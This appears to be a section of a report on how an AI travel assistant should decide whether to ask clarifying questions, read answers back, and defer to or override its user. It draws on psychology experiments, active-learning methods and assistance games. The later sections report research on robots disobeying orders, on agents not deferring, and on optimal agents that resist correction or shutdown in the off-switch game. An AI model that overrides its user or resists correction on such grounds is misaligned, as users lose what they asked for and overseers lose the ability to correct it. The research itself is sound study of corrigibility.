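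Experiments on guessing facts suggest that a second answer from the same person can add little accuracy. The psychologists Vul and Pashler asked 428 people eight questions, such as what percentage of the world's airports are in the United States, then asked for a second, different guess either immediately or three weeks later. Averaging the two guesses improved accuracy by 6.5% when the second came immediately and by 16% when it came three weeks later, according to Mind Hacks' *Average guesses to hit the mark* (2008).

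If these percentages refer to squared error and the two guesses are about equally good, independent errors would have given a 50% improvement. The actual figures would imply error correlations of about 0.87 immediately and 0.68 after three weeks. Waiting helps, probably because people forget their first guess, but averaging still left most of the error after three weeks, and a travel assistant can rarely wait that long.

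Other results are weaker still. In Astral Codex Ten's *Crowds Are Wise (And One's A Crowd)*, the blog's readers guessed a distance twice, and averaging each reader's two guesses reduced the error from 858 km to 845 km once the most extreme guesses were removed. Averaging two guesses from different people helped much more. Boing Boing (2009) describes an experiment on the dates of historical events in which simply guessing again did little. Another group, told to assume their first guess was wrong, think of reasons why, and guess again on that basis, gained about half as much as they would have from averaging with another person. But Chicago Booth's *The Hazards of Second-Guessing* reports research suggesting that the benefit can disappear when people second-guess themselves more explicitly.

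This is a good reason for projects that collect labels to send a repeated item to a different worker. An assistant can't ask someone else what its user wants, and averaging her answers may make no sense. The midpoint of "Friday" and "Sunday" is Saturday, which she never asked for. If she has no real opinion, like the person who scored the same greeting at 10, 50 and 100, the average doesn't estimate anything.

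Repetition also tires people, and a tired user may answer less carefully. Suppose a user's error rate is 10% the first time she is asked, 20% the second and 30% the third. The majority answer is then wrong 9.8% of the time, compared with 10% for her first answer alone, so the agent would do about as well to ask only once.

She may also change a correct first answer instead of copying it, because being asked twice suggests to her that it was wrong. An agent that treats her latest answer as a correction would then accept an error that its own repeated question caused.

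### Asking a different question

If repeating a question repeats the error, the agent can ask a different question that bears on the same decision. *Near-Optimal Bayesian Active Learning with Noisy Observations* (Golovin, Krause and Ray, 2010) shows how to choose such questions. It starts with a simple case in which exactly one of a fixed set of tests gives the wrong result, and the agent doesn't know which. The paper replaces each hypothesis with several copies, one for each test that might be wrong. Each copy predicts every result exactly, so the agent can rule out copies as if there were no errors. The agent needs to identify only the true hypothesis, not the true copy.

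The true hypothesis can be identified despite one wrong result if any two hypotheses predict different results on at least three tests. The true hypothesis then has one mismatch, and every other hypothesis has at least two. Repeating the test that went wrong doesn't help, because it would give the same wrong result.

The copies can also represent errors that affect several answers. Golovin and colleagues mention a disease whose symptoms differ between patients. In the wedding case, "wants to be at the ceremony" can have one copy in which the user made a slip, another in which the user misread the question and a third in which the user has the date wrong. The table shows what each of these users would probably say next, and what the two kinds of user who really want Sunday would probably say.

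| Why she said "Sunday" | Which day do you want to arrive? | Will you be at the ceremony? | What date is the ceremony? |
|---|---|---|---|
| She made a slip | Friday or Saturday | Yes | 12 June |
| She misread the question | Sunday | Yes | 12 June |
| She has the date wrong | Sunday | Yes | 13 June |
| She has changed her mind | Sunday | No | 12 June |
| The agent has misjudged the goal | Sunday | No | 12 June |

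Repeating the first question only distinguishes a slip from the other explanations. The second question distinguishes people who need to arrive before the ceremony from those who don't. If 3% of those who need to arrive before it mistakenly answer "no", 5% of those who don't mistakenly answer "yes", and the chance that she wants to arrive on Sunday starts at 49%, a "yes" lowers that chance to about 5% and a "no" raises it to 97%. The third question would help the agent explain her mistake to her, but by itself it gives the agent much less information about which flight to book.

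Golovin and colleagues designed their method to favour questions like the second one. It links every pair of possibilities that call for different actions and weights each link by the product of their probabilities. It then picks the question whose answer is expected to remove the most total link weight. A method that picks questions only to eliminate as many possibilities as it can may do far worse. Suppose there are 20 equally likely explanations, only one of which calls for the Sunday flight, and each question tests for one explanation. The agent needs to ask only about that one. The simpler method rates all 20 questions equally, so it may ask about ten of them on average.

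They prove that their method needs on average at most 2 ln(1/p) + 1 times as many questions as the best possible one, where p is the probability of the least likely copy. This guarantee is loose, since the factor is about 10 when p is 1%. They also tested a faster approximation on simulated people choosing between lotteries, where the agent had to identify which of four economic theories each person followed. The approximation was more accurate than the five methods they compared it with. Three of those did worse than choosing questions at random, including one that always chose the question with the most uncertain answer. When the agent also had to allow for uncertainty about the details of each theory, the approximation was no longer more accurate than the best of the other methods.

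Asking about whatever is most uncertain is probably a problem when some answers are hard to predict only because people give them more or less at random. Chen, Hassani and Krause (2016), in *Near-optimal Bayesian Active Learning with Correlated and Noisy Tests*, found a related flaw in the obvious way of extending the earlier method to persistent errors, which is to reduce the weight of a link after each answer instead of breaking it. In their example, this rule gives a coin toss a score of 0.18 and an error-free test only 0.112. A random answer is fairly unlikely under every hypothesis, so it shrinks all the weights without favouring any hypothesis. Their method reduces a hypothesis's weight only when the answer differs from the one most likely under that hypothesis, and it subtracts a correction that brings the score of a coin toss to zero.

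Chen and colleagues prove their guarantee by assuming that errors on different questions are independent once the agent has specified the underlying cause. An agent therefore has to list the causes that could spoil several answers together, and it can easily miss one. If the user thinks of the Sunday party as "the wedding", she would answer "yes" to "Will you be at the wedding?", and so would someone who had misread the arrival question. The agent would then confidently book the wrong day, even though it had asked a different question.

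## Whether another question is worth asking, and how to put it

Another question is worth asking only if the answer might lead the agent to choose a better action. The value of information is how much better the agent expects to do by acting after an answer than by acting without it. The agent should ask if that gain outweighs the drawbacks of asking.

Suppose the assistant has to book the wedding trip today. A right booking is worth 100 units to the user, a wrong one costs her 300 whichever day she wants, and each question costs her 5. After her first answer, the assistant puts the chance that she wants Sunday at 49%, or 48.6% to one more decimal place. If it books at once, Friday is very slightly the better bet:

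Book Friday now: 0.514 × 100 − 0.486 × 300 ≈ −94

The assistant could instead use a read-back, a question that restates what the agent understood, and what follows from it, and asks for confirmation. For example, it could say that she would land on Sunday 13 June, the day after her sister's wedding, and ask whether she wants that or would rather arrive before the ceremony. Say that users answer this correctly 95% of the time, whichever day they want. If the assistant follows the answer, it can expect

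Read-back: 0.95 × 100 − 0.05 × 300 − 5 = 75

It could also just ask for the arrival day again. On the earlier figures, a user who wants Sunday repeats it with probability 0.9, and a user who doesn't want it repeats it with probability 0.8, because misreadings and wrong dates are persistent errors. A second "Sunday" makes Sunday slightly the better bet, while any other answer favours Friday. The two cases contribute

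"Sunday" again, so book Sunday: 0.486 × 0.9 × 100 − 0.514 × 0.8 × 300 ≈ −80

Another day, so book Friday: 0.514 × 0.2 × 100 − 0.486 × 0.1 × 300 ≈ −4

Including the penalty for asking, the total is about −89. The plain repeat is therefore about 5 units better than booking at once, and the read-back is 169 units better, although both take her the same few seconds.

Even those 5 units depend on the two kinds of wrong booking being equally bad. With the losses used earlier in the report, 100 for a missed ceremony, 20 for an unwanted Friday ticket and 1 for a question, the assistant should book Friday whatever she says the second time, so repeating the question is worth nothing. The read-back still cuts the expected loss from about 10 units to about 3.

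If the agent's model of her mistakes is right, a question with no penalty for asking can never make it expect to do worse, because it can ignore the answer. If the model is wrong, asking can lead to a worse decision. An agent that treats a second "Sunday" as independent evidence becomes 94% sure and expects a Sunday booking to be worth 78, but on the figures above the booking is really worth about −94.

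### How REVOIR decides whether to ask

In real conversations, nobody gives the agent a list of goals with probabilities attached. The assistant that Nguyen-Hien and colleagues built, called REVOIR, uses a language model to supply them. Before each reply it goes through four steps:

1. It lists several things the user might mean and scores how well each fits the conversation so far.
2. It drafts some questions. For each question and each possible meaning, it simulates the answer that a user who meant this would give, and rescores the list as if it had heard that answer.
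3. It estimates how good its next action would be with the new scores, averages over the simulated answers, and subtracts the cost of the question and the answer. The result is the value of asking.
4. It estimates the value of acting at once. If the user can correct it afterwards, it adds the expected value of a second attempt and subtracts the cost of the correction.

REVOIR asks its best question only if asking has the higher value. Otherwise it acts.

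The fourth step is unusual because most earlier work on clarifying questions assumed that the conversation ends once the assistant acts. In one test, REVOIR used a small language model to answer ambiguous factual questions. With a generous allowance for long messages, it asked 5.6 questions per conversation when its first answer was final. When users could correct it, it asked 2.6 questions and received 1.3 corrections, and its answers were about as good. A system that kept asking until its uncertainty fell below a set level asked more questions when users could correct it, 9.9 instead of 3.9.

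Acting first works well only if people notice mistakes. Say the wedding ticket is refundable and having to correct a booking reduces its value to the user by 10 units. If she would catch 90% of wrong bookings, booking Friday at once is worth about 76 units, and using the read-back first is worth about 93. Booking first is better only if she catches practically every mistake, and then by less than one unit.

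Nguyen-Hien and colleagues had nine people read logged conversations in the role of the user and say whether the last answer would have satisfied them. Their verdicts matched the simulated user's in 72 of 89 cases, but they accepted ten of the 18 answers that the simulated user had rejected. Six of those ten looked satisfactory but conflicted with what the user was supposed to have meant. An assistant that relies on corrections may therefore receive fewer from real people than expected.

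REVOIR's best results came from ADAPT, a simulated kitchen in which an assistant prepares breakfast for someone with hidden preferences, such as non-dairy milk. The table gives the share of preferences each method satisfied for people whose profiles it had not seen.

| Method | Preferences satisfied | Questions asked |
|---|---|---|
| REVOIR, with example profiles of other people | 56% | 2.0 |
| REVOIR, without examples | 50% | 2.2 |
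| Model fine-tuned to ask questions | 43% | 9.5 |
| Model that always asks | 51% | 22.4 |
| Model told the preferences | 66% | 0 |

REVOIR reached 59% for people whose profiles were among its examples, while the fine-tuned model reached 44% for people it had trained on. REVOIR asked about a fifth as many questions.

The rule for deciding when to ask does not fully account for these figures, which come from a version that tracks each preference separately. A version that tracked whole profiles and had no examples satisfied only 33% to 36%, no better than a simple prompted model. The comparison with the model that always asks is stronger evidence for the rule, since REVOIR without examples did about as well with a tenth of the questions.

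Many other systems choose the question they expect to reduce their uncertainty most. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* trains agents to ask questions that narrow down the user's goal, and reports more completed tasks with very few extra exchanges. This works when the uncertainty matters to the task. But an assistant that is 90% sure of the travel date and 50% sure whether the user likes window seats would learn more, in bits, by asking about the seat, even if the date matters more. When Nguyen-Hien and colleagues changed REVOIR to seek information for its own sake, it asked 9.1 questions instead of 5.6 on the factual test, and its answers scored slightly lower. Lin and colleagues similarly argue that, for agents in general, whether stepping in now would change the outcome matters more than how likely a run is to fail.

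REVOIR's main weakness for the wedding problem is that both its model of the user and its tests assume truthful answers. The researchers also tested an inattentive user, who brushed off between 20% and 90% of the questions with replies such as "Just go with your best guess." REVOIR held up well, although its model of the user didn't include such replies. However, a brush-off is easy to recognise and contains no false information, whereas a false answer such as "Sunday the 13th" looks like a good one.

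REVOIR could also account for false answers. In the second step, it could simulate a user who wants to be at the ceremony but says "Sunday" anyway, as the wedding calculation does with its 0.8. Someone would have to supply realistic error rates for each wording and test the result on real people.

### Reading an answer back

Designers of telephone booking systems have long used two kinds of confirmation. With explicit confirmation, the system asks callers whether they want to fly to Boston. With implicit confirmation, it includes the destination it recognized in the next question, such as "What day do you want to fly to Boston?" Implicit confirmation saves a turn when the destination is right, but when it is wrong, the caller has to interrupt the conversation to object, and may answer the question about the day instead.

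A common design uses the recogniser's confidence to decide whether and how to confirm an answer. The system rejects the least certain guesses, confirms doubtful ones explicitly and fairly good ones implicitly, and accepts the best without comment. The decision should also depend on how serious a mistake would be. An assistant booking a trip to a wedding can mention the hotel in passing if it is 90% sure of it, but should still confirm the arrival day explicitly at the same confidence.

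Air traffic control depends on read-backs, in which the pilot repeats the controller's instruction and the controller listens for mistakes. This check can fail. Kim Cardosi and colleagues analysed recordings from US air traffic control in the 1990s and found that pilots made errors in fewer than 1% of read-backs, but that controllers left a substantial share of those errors uncorrected. A controller who has just cleared a plane to eleven thousand feet expects to hear "eleven thousand", and can miss the error when the pilot says "ten thousand".

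The travel assistant's user is in the controller's position. If she meant Friday and typed Sunday, she expects the assistant to repeat Friday, and she may approve "Sunday 13 June" without reading it, much as people in choice-blindness experiments missed most of the swaps. The read-back in the calculation also mentions that she would arrive the day after the wedding, which gives her another chance to notice the mistake. This also helps with misreadings and wrong dates, where "Sunday 13 June" alone would look right to her.

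It shouldn't push her towards an answer, though. In a 1974 experiment, Elizabeth Loftus and John Palmer showed students films of car accidents and asked how fast the cars were going. Students estimated about 41 miles an hour on average when the question said the cars "smashed" into each other, and about 32 when it said they "contacted" each other. An assistant that asks "You surely don't want to miss the ceremony?" makes it harder for her to say that she does.

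People also tend to agree with whatever a question proposes, which survey researchers call acquiescence. Suppose the assistant says, "You want to be at the ceremony, so I'll book Friday. Is that right?" If one user in ten says yes to anything, and the rest answer correctly 95% of the time, then 95.5% of those who want to be at the ceremony say yes, but so do 14.5% of those who want Sunday. The assistant can then be only 87% sure about the ceremony after a "yes", but 95% sure about Sunday after a "no", because users who agree with anything never say no.

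The simplest remedy is to offer both possibilities in similar words, such as arriving on Friday before the ceremony or on Sunday after it, and to allow that neither may be right. The person answering then can't reply with a bare "yes", and agreeing takes no less effort than disagreeing.

### Asking about the goal, or asking in another form

The assistant can also ask whether she will be at the ceremony, which still works if she misread "arrive" or has the wrong date in mind. Her answer also helps with later decisions, such as how many hotel nights to book. But the assistant then has to work out for itself which flight will get her there. If its calendar has the wrong date, she can truthfully say that she will be at the ceremony and still get a useless ticket. A read-back that states the wedding date gives her a chance to correct the calendar.

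The two questions therefore catch different mistakes. If the assistant can see the invitation and suspects that she has mixed up the dates, the question about the ceremony is enough. If it has only an old calendar entry, it should say what it believes and let her check.

The assistant could also change the form of the answer. It could show her a Friday flight and a Sunday flight on a calendar with the ceremony marked, and have her pick one. That makes a typing slip less likely and lets her see the conflict without remembering the date. The bet experiments give some reason to ask for a choice rather than a number, since the prices people put on long shots were badly inconsistent with their choices. But if she answers two forms of a question differently about something like a hotel upgrade, she may have no settled view, and her second answer doesn't necessarily correct the first.

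The assistant can also check some things without asking her. If it finds the Friday and Saturday hotel booking mentioned earlier, the chance that she wants Sunday falls to 15%, and booking a Friday flight at once is worth 40. The read-back is still worth 75, so the assistant should still ask, but much less is lost if she doesn't reply in time.

### Showing people that their answers conflict

The most direct approach is to show the user the conflicting statements and let her decide which one to change. In *When Choices Are Mistakes*, Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022) tested this with 110 participants, mostly students, who chose between lotteries. Participants first said which of several general rules for making choices they wanted applied on their behalf. One rule was that someone who picks A from A, B and C should also pick A when only A and B are available. On average, about 85% accepted each of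 the six standard rules.

They then made 33 lottery choices. The researchers had chosen many of these because people tend to break the rules on them. Accepting a rule made no clear difference to how often people broke it. They broke a rule 30% of the time when they had accepted it and 24% of the time when they had not. By analogy, a user can sincerely want to attend the ceremony and still choose a flight that makes her miss it.

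Finally, participants saw each conflict on one screen, with the rule they had accepted beside the choices that broke it. The only comment on the screen was that following the rule would have led to different choices. Participants could change their choices, drop the rule, do both, or leave everything as it was, and real money depended on what they did.

To check whether people were just being obedient, Nielsen and Rehbeck also included a reversed version of every rule, such as one that picks B after someone has picked A. Only about one in ten people accepted the reversed rules, and those who then broke them saw the same kind of screen.

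| Rule that the choices broke | Conflicts | Changed the choices to fit | Dropped the rule | Left the conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All six standard rules | 468 | 47% | 13% | 37% |
| Choose the same way when the question is repeated | 52 | 79% | 0% | 13% |
| Keep the same pick when another option disappears | 63 | 78% | 2% | 19% |
| Take the lottery with better odds of beating any given amount | 194 | 29% | 21% | 49% |
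| All six reversed rules | 124 | 20% | 35% | 33% |

In the remaining cases, people changed something but remained inconsistent, or changed both the rule and the choices.

Nielsen and Rehbeck treat the 47% as choices that people regarded as mistakes. The 20% for the reversed rules suggests that some of them were going along with whatever rule was on the screen. This problem was worse in an online version with 500 people and one of the harder rules, where people changed their choices to fit the rule in 31% of conflicts, whether it was the standard rule or its reverse.

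Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026), in *Reconsidering mistakes*, reanalysed the original data one rule at a time. People corrected their choices significantly more often for the standard rule than for its reverse in only two of the six cases: keeping the same pick when another option disappears, and transitivity (someone who prefers A to B and B to C should prefer A to C). The rule about repeated questions showed no significant difference despite its 79%, but hardly anyone had accepted its reverse, so there was little to compare it with.

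They then repeated the experiment online with 451 people, using the rule about the disappearing option. On average, people corrected 21% of their violations of the standard rule and 7% of their violations of the reversed one. The difference is real but much smaller than in the laboratory. Half of the online participants had also accepted the reversed rule, so many of them had probably not thought hard about the rules.

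Bayle and colleagues suggest that people correct conflicts they can easily understand. Transitivity is easy to see in a set of choices, while the rules that people seldom corrected mostly involve combining probabilities. If they are right, the wedding is a promising case, because anyone can see that Sunday comes after Saturday. But the evidence comes from lotteries, so it supports this only indirectly.

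*Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (2026) reviews earlier experiments and distinguishes those that presented people with an argument from those that showed them a conflict between their own statements. The classic example of the first kind is a 1974 study by Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky. It concerned the rule that someone choosing between two lotteries should ignore whatever they have in common. If both pay the same on 75 of 100 tickets, for instance, the amount those tickets pay shouldn't affect which lottery the person prefers.

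Slovic and Tversky gave 29 people two choices that tested this rule, showed each of them an argument for doing the opposite, and let them choose again. Many who had broken the rule broke it again, and breaking it was still the most common pattern. The sample was small and the choices were hypothetical, but a recent replication with 147 people and real money also found no overall shift towards the rule. About 41% broke it both before and after seeing the argument.

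The total stayed stable even though many people switched. In the repeat, 53% of those who had broken the rule followed it after reading the case for it, and 38% of those who had followed it broke it after reading the case against it. A travel assistant that argued well for Friday might likewise persuade some users who had good reasons for Sunday, so when a user changes their answer after an argument, that is weak evidence that the first answer was wrong.

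The assistant can instead word its question neutrally, as the screen did. It can say that the calendar puts the wedding on Saturday 12 June and that her answer has her arriving on the 13th, then ask whether the calendar is wrong, the arrival day is wrong, or both are right. The last option covers the possibility that she is coming for the party on Sunday evening. If she is like the participants who left about a third of their conflicts in place, she may ignore the problem, and the assistant shouldn't read her silence as agreement.

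### When to stop asking

When there are two options and both kinds of mistake are equally bad, the value-of-information calculation gives a simple stopping rule. The agent should stop asking once

belief in the leading option ≥ accuracy of the best remaining question − cost of asking / difference between a right and a wrong action

For the wedding, the threshold is 0.95 − 5/400, or about 94%. The assistant starts at 51%, so it should use the read-back. If she then chooses Friday, it is 95.3% sure, and if she confirms Sunday, it is 94.7% sure. Both are above the threshold, so it should book without asking a second question. For a hotel, where the right choice might be only 20 units better than the wrong one, the threshold is 0.95 − 5/20, or 70%.

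The accuracy used in this rule must be that of the next question, given everything that has gone wrong so far. If she misunderstood the read-back, she will probably misunderstand it again, so the assistant can't count on 95% accuracy again. Questions also become more tiresome. In one version of their experiment, Nielsen and Rehbeck charged people $1 to go without a rule, so people accepted more rules and had more conflicts to resolve. They left 33% of the first conflicts unresolved and 65% of the last.

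If the best remaining question is only 80% accurate and asking it lowers the payoff by 10 units, the confidence threshold for stopping falls to 0.80 − 10/400, or about 78%. An assistant that is 78% confident should stop asking because more questions wouldn't help enough, even though its booking would be worth only about 12 units on average.

The rule can also stop too early, because it looks only one question ahead, as REVOIR does. Say a train suits the user better than a flight only if she can leave early and can also manage her own luggage, and each is 40% likely. A "yes" to either question leaves the train only 40% likely to be the better choice, so neither question seems worth asking, even though two yeses would change the booking. An agent can avoid this by asking about both conditions together.

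Her reply to the read-back also helps the assistant decide whether to stop asking. If she has seen the ceremony's date, been told she would arrive a day late, and still says "Sunday", a slip, a misreading and a wrong date are all unlikely. If the assistant asked again, she would mostly learn that it doesn't accept her answer, and she might change it just to get the booking done.

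## Deferring or overriding: what assistance games show

Once another question is no longer worth asking, the assistant has to either follow the user's answer or act on its own estimate of what she wants. Assistance games, in which the human and the assistant share a payoff but only the human knows what it depends on, help show when each option does better.

One of the simplest assistance games is the off-switch game, from Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues' *The Off-Switch Game* (2016). A robot is considering an action that might help or harm a human. The human knows what the action is worth to her, while the robot has only a probability for each possible value. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, which is worth zero, or propose the action and wait for the human to either allow it or switch the robot off.

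The game was designed to study whether robots would let people turn them off. But Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017) point out in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* that it fits any decision an agent could leave to a human. In the wedding case, the agent could propose booking the Friday flight, and the user could accept or refuse.

### Deferring to someone who never errs

If the human allows the action whenever it would help her and stops it whenever it would harm her, waiting for her decision is always as good for the robot as the better of its other two options, acting and switching off. Waiting gives the same result as acting when the action would help, and zero, the same as switching off, when it would harm her.

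Say the action is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Then

Acting: 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2

Deferring: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6

The extra 4 units come from her stopping harmful actions. Even a robot that is 99% sure the action is good gains slightly by deferring, since acting is worth 9.8 and deferring 9.9. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare this to the rule that free information never makes a decision worse, because the robot learns from her choice whether the action is good. If lightning switched the robot off at random, the robot would learn nothing from it and have no reason to stay exposed to lightning.

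### Deferring to someone who makes mistakes

Now suppose she makes the wrong choice with probability e, whether the action is good or bad. Deferring is then worth

0.6 × (1 − e) × 10 − 0.4 × e × 10 = 6 − 10e

This is more than 2 as long as e is below 0.4. The robot therefore does better leaving the decision to someone who is wrong 39% of the time, because it would be wrong 40% of the time if it acted on its own.

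| Chance that the action is good | Value of acting | Value of deferring | Defer if the error rate is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2 | 6 − 10e | 40% |
| 80% | 6 | 8 − 10e | 20% |
| 95% | 9 | 9.5 − 10e | 5% |
| 99% | 9.8 | 9.9 − 10e | 1% |
| 100% | 10 | 10 − 10e | never |

When a good action helps as much as a bad one harms, whoever is less likely to be wrong should decide. In the last row, any chance of human error makes deferring worse. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that, in general, when a robot is certain what the human wants, deferring is best only if the human never errs. Their example is a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. The car is certain it should drive there safely, but a toddler who found a big red off switch would press it for no good reason.

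Gains and losses are often unequal. Deferring and acting lead to different results only when the human says no, so the robot has to compare the harm she would prevent with the benefit she would block. If the action is good with probability p, a good action gains G and a bad one loses L, the robot should defer when

e < (1 − p) × L / (p × G + (1 − p) × L)

If the harm from a bad action would be ten times the benefit of a good one, a robot that is 95% sure its action is good should still defer to anyone with an error rate below 34%.

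In the wedding example, the action is booking Friday, and the assistant books Sunday if she refuses. The losses used earlier give G = 100 for a missed ceremony and L = 20 for an unwanted Friday ticket. When the assistant was 95% sure of Friday, it should have left the decision to her only if her error rate was below about 1%. After her first "Sunday", it was only 51% sure, which raises the threshold to 16%. The read-back had an error rate of 5%, below that threshold, so the assistant should follow her reply to it, even if she says "Sunday" again.

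### Mistakes that depend on the stakes

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also consider a human who is Boltzmann-rational, and so makes most of her mistakes when little is at stake. They describe the robot's belief about the action's value by a bell curve with average μ and variance σ², and show that

gain from deferring = σ² × R − |μ| × C

Here R measures how sharply her chance of allowing the action rises with its value, and C is the chance that she overrules the robot's best guess. If her decisions were random, R would be zero and overruling the robot would lose value on average. The robot gains more by deferring when it is more uncertain and when her decisions follow the action's value more closely.

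Deferring stays worthwhile at a higher overall error rate if the person makes fewer mistakes when the stakes are high. If the robot's belief about the value of its action has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 10, deferring stops being worthwhile at an error rate of about 38% when the person is equally likely to err at any stakes, and at about 42% when she errs mostly at low stakes. The difference is small because someone who is wrong that often is nearly guessing.

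A designer could try to make a robot defer more by exaggerating its uncertainty about what the human wants. This worked in simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, but beyond a point it made the robot less useful to the human. The loss of usefulness was greater when the robot had more actions to choose from, because it still had to pick one to propose. A travel assistant with no idea what its user wants could ask her to approve every booking, but most of its suggestions would be bad.

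### Refusing good actions and approving bad ones

People may be more likely to make one kind of mistake than the other. Wängberg and colleagues therefore use separate error rates for good and bad actions. In the worked case, if she stops a good action with probability a and allows a bad one with probability b, deferring is worth

6 − 6a − 4b

Someone who approves everything has a = 0 and b = 1, so deferring to her is worth 2, the same as acting without asking. Deferring to someone who approves every good action and half of the bad ones is worth 4. Deferring to her helps despite her tendency to say yes, because her refusals are still reliable.

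Their analysis allows the robot's belief to have any shape, and reduces the decision to five numbers: the chance that the action is good, the average values of a good action and a bad one, and the human's reliability with each. But the derivation multiplies average values by average reliability, which works only if her mistakes are unrelated to the stakes among good actions and among bad ones. Suppose good actions are equally likely to be worth 1 or 19, and she wrongly refuses 40% of the small ones and none of the large ones. Her error rate for good actions is 20% and their average value is 10, so the formula gives a loss of 2 units per good action, when the real loss is 0.2. A Boltzmann-rational person also makes fewer mistakes when more is at stake, so an agent that used the formula would override her too readily.

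### Can a robot do better by disobeying?

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) considers a longer interaction, in which the human orders an action each round and the robot either carries it out or does something else. An action's value is a weighted sum of its features, which for a flight might be price and departure time. The human knows the weights, and the robot learns about them from her orders.

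"Should Robots Be Obedient?" proves that a robot with a correct model of the human does at least as well on average as one that follows every order. The robot uses all her orders so far, including the latest, to estimate the value of each available action, and takes the best. The action she ordered is one of these, so the robot's choice can't have a lower expected value than obeying. The two robots behave identically only if she never makes mistakes.

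If a user has chosen the morning flight in 19 of 20 similar cases and now orders the evening one, such a robot might conclude that she made a mistake and book the morning flight. It will sometimes be wrong, but if its model is right, it will gain more than it loses.

In the simulations, the human chose among ten actions with ten features each. The robot's advantage over an obedient robot grew until it equaled everything the human lost through her mistakes. By then the robot followed only the orders that were best for her. When the human was less reliable, the robot eventually gained more from disobeying but took longer to learn what she wanted.

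The simulated robot uses maximum likelihood, choosing the weights that make the human's orders most probable, with no prior belief about the weights. After a single order, those are weights under which the order was right, so the robot follows the human's first order whenever some set of weights could make that order the best choice. A robot with a strong prior belief might disobey from the start.

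Maximum likelihood also protects the robot's ranking of actions when it misjudges how noisy the human is. If it assumes twice as much noise, it doubles all its estimated weights, which leaves the ranking unchanged. A robot with a prior lacks this protection, because the assumed noise determines how far her orders shift what it already believed. The travel assistant has a prior, based on the calendar and her original request. It could avoid the problem by ignoring both, but they are its best evidence that "Sunday" might be a mistake.

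### When the robot's model leaves something out

Milli and colleagues then gave the robot the wrong list of features. When the list included irrelevant ones, the robot was more obedient than it would have been with the right list, and it still did better than a fully obedient robot. When features were missing, it disobeyed too often and could do worse than a fully obedient robot. Similarly, an assistant that tracks price and departure time but not which airport the user's parents can drive to may treat her choice of airport as carelessness and keep correcting it.

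They suggest a way to detect when a robot's list of features is incomplete. With a complete list, the robot should follow nearly every order if it treats each as the first it has received. One exception is an order for an option exactly halfway between two others on every feature the robot knows, because no weights make that option better than both. Such orders should be rare, so if the robot sees many orders it can't explain, its list is probably incomplete.

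The robot therefore obeys for the first ten rounds and works out what it would have done based on each order alone. If it would have disobeyed more than a small share of the orders, it always obeys from then on. Otherwise, it starts using its own judgment. In the simulations, this improved results when features were missing from the robot's list and did no harm when the list was complete.

The check needs a history of orders, so it can't be used to judge a single surprising answer. It also misses persistent errors, which the robot then learns as if they were preferences.

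Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, describes another way the check can fail. Suppose the robot can't tell two actions apart, and whenever it tries to do either, it does the worse one. The human always orders the better one. The robot predicts her orders perfectly, passes the check and then repeats the worse action indefinitely. A travel assistant could fail this way if it recorded refundable and non-refundable tickets as the same. It would predict every flight the user chose and then buy her the wrong kind of ticket.

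### When each knows something the other does not

In the original off-switch game, the human knows everything relevant. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops this assumption and shows that an agent may then do better by not always deferring, even when the human reasons perfectly.

In their example, an assistant has code that would delete files for a user. The user knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, but not whether the code is legacy or modern. The assistant knows only which kind of code it has. The four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth zero.

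| User's system | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, a user with version 1.0 should refuse, because running the code is worth −1 to her on average. A user with version 2.0 should agree, because running it is worth 2 to her on average. Averaged over both versions, always asking is worth 1.

The assistant does better by running legacy code immediately and asking only about modern code. Running legacy code is worth 1 on average. When the assistant asks, a user who knows its policy can work out that the code is modern, so she refuses it on version 1.0 and accepts it on version 2.0, which is worth 2.5 on average. The policy is worth 1.75 overall.

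If the assistant could tell her which kind of code it has, she could make the right decision every time, for an average of 2. Garber and colleagues prove that always deferring is optimal when the agent can pass on everything it has observed. It's also optimal if the human already knows everything the agent knows. This is another reason for the travel assistant to mention the date of the ceremony in the read-back. If she doesn't know that Sunday is the day after the wedding and the assistant leaves the decision to her without saying so, she will decide without information the assistant has.

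In a variant with three system versions, giving the user more detail about her own system raises the best achievable average from 1 to 4/3, but the assistant then asks less often. With that detail, she benefits more from learning which kind of code the assistant has, and the assistant can signal this only by asking about one kind and not the other. A little communication can have the same effect. How often an agent defers is therefore a poor measure of how well it serves someone.

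### Costly questions and options that are hard to compare

These results assume that deferring doesn't itself lower the payoff. If using the human's attention lowers the payoff by 1 unit in the worked case, the error threshold falls from 40% to 30%. At 95% confidence, the robot shouldn't defer even to someone who never errs, because deferring is worth 8.5 and acting is worth 9. *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* (2022) identifies two more assumptions, a single round and a rational human, and shows that minor changes to any of the three can make an optimal agent resist correction. It also suggests that an agent may stay close enough to correctable to avoid the worst outcomes.

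*The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) adds a stage in which the human first tells the robot about her preferences. In the paper's example, she compares pairs of risottos made with different amounts of butter. The robot uses her answers to estimate how much she would like a risotto with any given amount, and how uncertain each estimate is. It then decides whether to make a new recipe, stay with the old one or let her choose.

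They confirm the main results of the original game. If the human makes random mistakes and the robot is certain about her preferences, deferring is never the best choice. If the robot is uncertain, whether deferring is best depends on how large her mistakes are and how uncertain the robot is.

In 1,000 simulations, each with 30 noisy comparisons, a robot that kept only its single best estimate of a person's tastes never deferred. Robots that tracked their uncertainty sometimes deferred, and which of three methods they used made little difference. The robot with a single estimate had learned from the same noisy answers, so it had no better reason to be sure. An assistant that records "prefers aisle seats" after one booking, without noting how uncertain this is, could go wrong in the same way.

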